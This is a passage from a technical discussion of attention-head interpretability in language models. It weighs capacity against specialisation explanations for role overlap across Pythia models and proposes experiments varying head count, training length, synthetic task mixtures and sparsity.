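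Most Pythia models end training with about the same performance on the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues used, though their general loss differs. If roles per head differed between these final models, better performance on the tasks would not be the reason.

### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights, so two models with the same architecture can end up with different heads. A difference between the two models in each contrast might therefore come from this randomness instead of model size. To measure such variation, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more versions of each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints.

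Of the five models in the contrasts, only Pythia 410M has these repeated runs, but they still help because 410M appears in two of the three contrasts. Suppose roles per head has a standard deviation of $s$ across runs. With one run of each model and $s$ known, a difference must exceed about $2.8s$ to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs of 410M and one run of 1.4B, the threshold is about $2.4s$, even though $s$ must be estimated from the ten runs.

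For example, if the ten 410M runs averaged 1.60 roles per head with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 1.4B model's value would have to be below about 1.36, assuming that runs of the 1.4B model would vary by the same amount. More 410M runs would help little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the single 1.4B run.

Two of the ten 410M runs are outliers, in which Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden rises in loss and unusually low final accuracy. Researchers should report the contrast both with and without these runs. Including them could inflate the estimate of normal variation, but excluding them might hide the possibility that a larger model's only run is also unusual.

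The extra runs differ in both their initial weights and the order of their training text. The original models were trained on text in the same order at every size, so some of the variation between runs may not affect the contrasts. Yin and Steinhardt's published scores can't be combined directly with scores from the extra runs, because they used models trained on a version of the dataset with near-duplicates removed, while the extra runs use the standard version.

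Pythia has both versions of every model in the contrasts. Comparing the two versions of Pythia 1.4B, for example, would give a rough check on how stable its result is. If they differed from each other as much as either differed from Pythia 410M, the contrast between the two sizes would be unconvincing. However, the two versions were trained on different data, which could also cause such a difference, so this comparison isn't equivalent to repeating the same training run.

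Individual heads can vary a lot between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures up to 50 times each. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and they varied more in deeper models.

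This matters for the contrasts because many induction and function vector heads are in or near the middle layers. It also means that variation measured in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, could underestimate the variation in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which have 32. Bali and colleagues found that unstable heads in deeper layers tended to be more important than other heads in the same layer, so researchers can't safely ignore them.

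However, the number of roles per head can be stable even when individual heads are not. Two runs could assign the same roles to different heads and still have the same average. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns, not the number of roles, so we can't get the value of $s$ from their results. Head count also affects their method, because a head is more likely to have a close match in a layer with more heads.

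*Start Making Sense(s)* found a different kind of variation in nine extra runs of Pythia 14M. Attention from ambiguous words to the words that clarify them always rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. If a role can form in either of two layers, the values for its overlap with another role may also fall into two groups. An average and standard deviation would hide those groups, so researchers should plot each run separately.

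Van der Wal and colleagues mention other repeated runs, but these don't provide the missing evidence. Ten are GPT-2 runs with 124 or 355 million parameters. The two sizes also differ in head count, so these runs could show how much overlap varies between runs but not which explanation is correct. Another ten are runs of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but their intermediate checkpoints are not public.

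Pythia 160M and 1B are another useful pair because they have similar numbers of heads (144 and 128), but the 1B model has more than nine times as many non-embedding parameters. The capacity explanation predicts only slightly more overlap in the 1B model than in the 160M model, while the specialisation explanation predicts less. Ten training runs are available for the 160M model. The two models also differ in depth and head dimension (64 and 256), which complicates the comparison.

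### Variation between measurements

Repeated measurements of the same model can differ as well. If $s_m$ is the standard deviation between measurements and a researcher averages $m$ of them, the total standard deviation for one model is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{s_m^2}{m}}$$

More prompts and repeated circuit searches reduce the second term, but only more training runs can reduce the first.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches for the same task in the same model can produce different circuits that do the same work. This can skew comparisons between models. If repeated searches agree less in one model than in another, the circuits found for two different tasks will also tend to share less in that model, even if the tasks are no more separate.

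Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing the overlap between two tasks' circuits by the overlap between circuits found in repeated runs on one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Connections vary more than heads, so the problem would probably affect a comparison of heads less.

### Predicted results

No published study appears to have used these contrasts to separate the capacity and specialisation explanations. Yin and Steinhardt studied all five models and scored every head for induction and function vectors, but did not compare role overlap within the equal-head pairs. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied 410M, 1B and 1.4B, but varied the words within a task instead of comparing different tasks. *Start Making Sense(s)* analysed heads in Pythia 14M and 410M, which differ in both head count and parameter count.

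The table gives the predicted change in roles per working head from the first model or checkpoint to the second. The role-replication predictions assume that the number of heads per role grows in proportion to head count. The mixture combines head-count capacity with specialisation. All predictions assume that depth and other differences have no effect of their own.

If the number of roles per head stays the same in the equal-head pairs, comparing 410M with 1B can distinguish capacity from replication. If it falls, checkpoints and equal-loss comparisons can show whether training or total head dimension is responsible. The mixture makes no firm prediction for 410M and 1B, because fewer heads and better training would have opposite effects on roles per head. Models with equal loss but different head counts best distinguish the mixture from pure specialisation.

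| Comparison | Capacity: head count | Capacity: total dimension | Specialisation | Role replication | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M to 1.4B, and 2.8B to 6.9B | No change | Lower | Lower | No change; heads per role also stays the same | Lower |
| 410M to 1B | Higher | Slightly lower | Lower | No change; heads per role falls by two thirds | Higher, lower or no change |
| Earlier to later checkpoint of one model | No change or higher | No change or higher | Lower | No change; heads per role also stays the same | Lower, unless new roles offset it |
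| 410M to 1.4B at equal loss | No change | Lower | No change | No change; heads per role also stays the same | No change |
| 410M to 2.8B at equal loss | Lower | Lower | No change | No change; heads per role rises 2.7 times | Lower |

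## Tests that require training new models

Researchers who train their own models can choose what changes between them, which the Pythia contrasts don't allow.

### Head count and training length

The most direct test is to train one model for every combination of head count and training length, keeping width, depth and source of text the same. The outcome is role overlap, measured on the scale from 0 to 1 that doesn't require choosing a list length.

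Head count can't change entirely on its own, though. If the heads in a layer divide a fixed total dimension, adding heads makes each one smaller. If every head keeps its dimension, adding heads adds parameters. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, tried both in 24-layer versions of BERT. They fixed the total head dimension in a model of width 1,024 and the dimension of each head, at 128, in a model of width 512. The scores are for a question-answering benchmark, out of 100:

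| Heads per layer | Fixed total: head dimension | Fixed total: parameters | Fixed total: score | Fixed head dimension: parameters | Fixed head dimension: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 336 million | 90.89 | 168 million | 89.60 |
| 16 | 64 | 336 million | 90.61 | 218 million | 90.43 |
| 32 | 32 | 336 million | 90.45 | 319 million | 90.95 |

More heads lowered the score slightly when each head shrank and raised it when each head kept its size.

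Bhojanapalli and colleagues explain the first trend with a theorem. A head can produce every possible attention pattern over $n$ tokens only if its dimension is at least $n$. Suppose a head has one dimension and reads two tokens whose vectors are the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the head has learned, so its attention scores are both zero and it must attend equally to both tokens. Most of BERT's training sequences had 128 tokens, and dividing 1,024 dimensions among more than eight heads leaves each with fewer than 128.

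A test of head count therefore needs two arms, one for each choice. With 12 layers and a residual stream of width 512, they could look like this:

| Heads per layer | Total heads | Arm 1: head dimension | Arm 1: parameters without embeddings | Arm 2: head dimension | Arm 2: parameters without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 128 | 37.7 million | 64 | 31.5 million |
| 8 | 96 | 64 | 37.7 million | 64 | 37.7 million |
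| 16 | 192 | 32 | 37.7 million | 64 | 50.3 million |

The arms share the middle model, so there are five architectures. If overlap falls with head count in both arms, the number of heads is the most likely cause, because head dimension shrinks in only one arm and parameters grow in only the other. Better performance would also be an unlikely cause if performance rose in one arm and fell in the other, as it did in BERT. If overlap falls only in arm 2, total dimension is probably the cause. If it falls only in arm 1, the cause may be that narrower heads have less room for a second role. A third arm with eight heads per layer and head dimensions of 32, 64 and 128 would test this.

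Shrinking the MLPs to keep parameters equal in arm 2 would create a new problem, since attention heads might take over work that the MLPs would otherwise do.

The next table shows what one arm might produce. All the overlap values are invented:

| Result | Heads per layer | 2 billion tokens | 8 billion tokens | 32 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure capacity | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
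| | 16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pure specialisation | 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| | 8 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| | 16 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Interaction | 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| | 16 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the first case only head count matters, and in the second only training matters. In the third, training separates roles, but only if the model has spare heads to move them to. In that case, a researcher who trained every model for 2 billion tokens would conclude that head count has no effect, and one who used only four heads per layer would conclude that training has almost no effect.

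The interaction is the difference between how much training lowers overlap with 16 heads and with 4:

$$(O_{16,\text{short}} - O_{16,\text{long}}) - (O_{4,\text{short}} - O_{4,\text{long}})$$

In the invented interaction case, this is $0.40 - 0.04 = 0.36$, and in the other two cases it is zero. It would also be zero if head count and training each lowered overlap by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, but overlap would then fall both across the rows and down the columns.

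This difference combines four cells, so it is noisier than a comparison of two models. If overlap varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 and each cell has five runs, the difference must exceed about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level. With five architectures, three training lengths and five runs per cell, the two arms require 75 models in total.

Each training length needs its own run with a full learning rate schedule. Taking the short and medium results from checkpoints of the long runs would use less compute, but the learning rate would still be high at those checkpoints, whereas a complete short run ends with a low one.

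Under the specialisation explanation, training also narrows heads further in larger models. A grid at one width and depth can't test this, but repeating the grid at twice the width with the same head counts would.

No published experiment appears to have measured role overlap across such a grid. Tokui and colleagues' models with different head counts resemble arm 1, and Catteau and colleagues' small BERTs, trained on datasets of different sizes, are close to a single row, but neither study measured overlap.

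### More roles than heads

Another way to create a shortage of heads is to keep their number fixed and add roles. Synthetic tasks let researchers choose how many roles a model needs, which nobody knows for natural text. Researchers could train small 16-head models on mixtures of 2 to 32 tasks, each needing a different attention pattern. One task might require attention to the previous token, another to the first token and another to the largest number so far. The tasks must differ enough that one general rule can't solve several of them.

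Suppose each role takes two heads. The table gives the average number of roles per working head if the model avoids sharing as far as possible, and if each role takes its two heads at random:

| Tasks | Head–role pairs | Sharing avoided | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 16 | 32 | 2 | 2.27 |
| 32 | 64 | 4 | 4.06 |

The strict form of the capacity explanation, in which sharing comes from a shortage of heads, predicts a flat line up to eight tasks and a rise after that. The weaker form, in which spare heads merely make sharing less likely, predicts a gradual rise from the start. The two forms are easiest to tell apart at around eight tasks.

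If the specialisation explanation is right, heads in a model trained on four tasks would begin training with mixed roles and end with one role each. With 32 tasks, training could reduce the average number of roles per head below four only if some roles were each performed by a single head.

Roles may well adjust in this way. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a task that requires induction. The model sees two images, each followed by a label, then one of the images again, and must give that image's label. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, so a role can evidently spread over more heads than it needs.

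The threshold at eight tasks is therefore not fixed. A model with two tasks might use eight heads for each, then cut this to four when it has to learn two more. Reducing replication would free heads for the new tasks, so overlap might stay at zero well past the predicted threshold. The researcher should measure heads per role in every model instead of assuming it is constant.

If every model sees the same total number of examples, adding tasks also reduces the number each task gets. A task in a mixture of 32 gets one sixteenth as many as a task in a mixture of two. More sharing of heads in the model trained on 32 tasks could then mean that its heads had not finished specialising. Giving every task the same number of examples removes this problem but lengthens training for the larger mixtures, so it would be best to run both versions.

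Tasks with steps in common raise a different difficulty, because sharing heads may help the model. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with six layers of six heads on mixtures of related tasks. For example, a model learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits while learning to subtract numbers of up to 32. It could then often add numbers longer than any it had added in training, whereas models trained only on addition could not.

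Cai and colleagues ablated each of the 36 heads and compared the resulting losses in accuracy on the two tasks. In most task groups, the tasks depended on the heads more similarly when the ability to handle longer inputs transferred better between them. They found no such link between addition and a control task that only copies the first number. The results are correlations across checkpoints, so they don't prove that sharing heads causes the transfer. But if it does, related tasks would still share heads even in a model with plenty to spare, so a test of capacity should use tasks where learning one doesn't help with the other.

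Enough heads may not guarantee separation either. In Sagitova and colleagues' single-layer model, heads with the standard attention rule learned mixtures of features even with eight heads for three features. When the informative token contained a handwritten digit, ten standard heads each learned a mixture of digits, while ten heads with the modified rule, which lets a head contribute almost nothing, learned clearly distinct digits.

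For the modified rule, Sagitova and colleagues also found that when the signal could take only a fixed number of forms, the error stopped falling once the model had one head for each form. The strict capacity explanation predicts this kind of threshold, although this one is in error, not overlap.

### Removing heads and retraining

Researchers can also change capacity within one model. Suppose a model has eight heads, with three for role A, three for role B and two idle. A researcher could permanently disable A's heads and continue training. Role A might then re-form on the idle heads or move to B's heads. In a second version, the researcher would also disable the idle heads, leaving only B's three.

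If a shortage of heads causes sharing, the roles should overlap more in the second version. If the specialisation explanation is right, any overlap should fade with further training in both versions, since three heads are enough for two roles if B drops one. A control model should train with all its heads for the same number of extra steps, because the extra training alone could change the overlap.

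Singh and colleagues provide the closest precedent. They wrote software that can fix chosen activations throughout training, not just afterwards, and used it to train their model with only one active head in the second layer. They did this once for each of the eight heads, always from the same initial weights. All eight versions solved the task almost perfectly but took longer to learn it than the full model. The extra heads evidently sped up learning but weren't needed to solve the task.

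This task needs only one role in the second layer, so that role had no other to merge with. Requiring a second role there would be a small change to the experiment. It would show whether a single head can learn both roles and, with two or more active heads, whether the roles end up in different heads.

Retraining results will be harder to interpret if the first removal leaves some of the heads that perform role A. In the fully trained model, disabling the strongest induction head lowered accuracy only to about 98%, because the other seven induction heads could compensate. Disabling any other single head had almost no effect. A researcher who removed one head and saw role A continue might think the role had moved, when several heads had been performing it all along. To avoid this confusion, role A should fail immediately after the removal, before any retraining.

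The order in which heads take on a role also depends on which others are active. The head that learned fastest alone became the strongest in the full model, but the second strongest in the full model was the third slowest to learn alone. So the heads that take over when others are removed may not be the ones that would have developed the role in a smaller model. Training a model of the reduced size from scratch is a useful comparison.

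### Adding heads to a trained model

Adding heads usually disrupts a trained model, because the new heads write noise into the residual stream. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the new heads' value vectors by a mask $c$ that starts at zero. If a layer grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$ heads, its output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} W_O^{i} r_i + \sum_{i=n_1+1}^{n_2} W_O^{i} (c \odot r_i)$$

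where $r_i$ is head $i$'s weighted average of value vectors, $W_O^i$ is its output matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. With $c = 0$, the second sum vanishes and the model's predictions are exactly what they were before. The new heads keep the standard dimension of 64 and can start with any weights. The researcher then raises the mask gradually as training continues.

*Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) does something similar for head dimension. It lengthens the vectors that existing heads produce and sets the new output weights to zero, so that the predictions again stay the same. Together, the two methods allow three copies of one checkpoint to continue training on the same text. One stays as it is, one gets wider heads and one gets more heads. The predicted change in roles per working head is:

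| Copy | Capacity: head count | Capacity: total dimension | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No change | No change | Lower |
| Wider heads | No change | Lower | Lower by the same amount |
| More heads | Lower | Lower | Lower by the same amount |

All three copies start with identical roles, which removes much of the variation between training runs. The starting checkpoint must contain some shared heads, or there would be nothing to separate.

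A null result would be ambiguous, however. Training puts little pressure on a role that already works to move, so the new heads might stay idle or learn something else, even though a model with the same number of heads from the start might have kept the roles apart. To check for this, the researcher could train the enlarged architecture from scratch and compare it with the enlarged copy. The learning rate also has to be high enough for roles to move, and it should be the same for all three copies.

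Attention heads can change roles during training, at least in some settings. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, random initial weights sometimes led too many heads towards the same combination of features. Some of those heads later switched to another combination, and the error fell.

### Training pressure at a fixed size

If a shortage of heads forces a model to share them, no change to training alone should be able to separate the roles without making predictions worse. This can be tested by adding a penalty for similar heads to the loss $L$:

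$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{g<h} \cos^2(o_g, o_h)$$

Here $o_g$ and $o_h$ are the outputs of two heads in the same layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If overlap falls as $\lambda$ rises and $L$ stays the same, the original model could have separated its roles more without raising $L$. If $L$ also rises, the model may have had too few heads, or sharing heads between roles may have been useful for another reason.

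But this penalty only makes heads write in different directions. Two heads could each copy names and detect repeats, yet incur no penalty because their outputs are orthogonal. Researchers would still need ablations to show that the heads' roles had separated.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron or attention channel (one dimension of a head's query, key or value vectors) can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one function over many components.

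Gao and colleagues tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a given loss. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks needs nine connections, two MLP neurons and one attention head. It uses one query–key channel and one value channel of that head.

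The comparison holds overall loss constant, so better prediction can't explain the smaller circuits. It doesn't control for model size, though. Making a model sparser at a fixed size raised its loss, so a sparse model presumably had to be larger to match the dense one. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights both lowered the loss and made circuits smaller. That looks more like an effect of capacity, since the same number of connections could be placed in more possible positions.

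A small circuit can also share its heads with other tasks. The four main components for closing quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only nine. The head's other channels could also serve other functions. Gao and colleagues found that some components had a single meaning across all their training text but others did not, especially in circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that a little sharing may be fundamentally advantageous. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports separation at a much finer level than the head, with a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights having their own explanations, unlike in dense models.

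Sheng and Fu kept the size constant by training the same architecture at five levels of sparsity, from dense to 90% zeros, with three runs at each. They calculated what share of a combined proof's circuit lay outside the circuits for its separate rules, but reported averages over all sparsity levels, which don't show whether sparsity reduces sharing.

The averages do show an effect of training history. All the models had the same reinforcement learning on combined proofs, but their earlier supervised training differed. After a full curriculum, 34% of a combined proof's circuit was outside the single-rule circuits in one set of runs and 16% in another. After supervised training on only single rules or only combined proofs, the share was at most about 5%.

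So training can change how much circuits overlap in models with the same number of heads, as the specialisation explanation requires. The models with less overlap were also much better at the task. But the models trained without a full curriculum averaged no more than about 33% accuracy, and a circuit from a model that usually fails is hard to interpret. The circuits also consist of attention channels and MLP neurons, so the result may not apply to whole heads.

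Researchers could also keep model size fixed and vary the attention mechanism. They could train matched models with the standard attention rule and with Sagitova and colleagues' modified one or, as Venkatesh suggests, with and without grouped-query attention. In either case, they should measure the overlap between roles, not just the number of heads needed for one task.

### What small models can show about large ones

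Small synthetic models are most useful for showing what is possible. If a 16-head model separates eight roles only after long training, then spare heads are not always enough on their own. But we could infer little from how many steps this took about a language model with thousands of heads, where roles are more numerous, occur at different rates and have no clear boundaries.

Details of the setting can reverse a result. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, redundant heads add noise that the standard attention rule can't remove. They point out that redundant components do almost no harm in other theoretical work, on models that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Pressure to eliminate duplicate heads would therefore exist only in the first setting. Singh and colleagues' model has no MLPs, so attention has to do all the work, whereas a language model could free a head by moving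 part of a role into its MLPs.

Some findings do carry over. Cai and colleagues saw the same transfer between related tasks when they fine-tuned SmolLM, a pretrained language model with 360 million parameters. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse circuits counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. But those dense models were also small. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

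The grid of head counts and training lengths has an advantage here because it can use ordinary text and an ordinary architecture. A researcher could run it in full at about 40 million parameters, then train only the four corner cells at 400 million. If the interaction kept its sign and rough size over that tenfold increase, it would be reasonable to expect a similar interaction in models a few times larger, but extending the result to 70 billion parameters would still be a guess.
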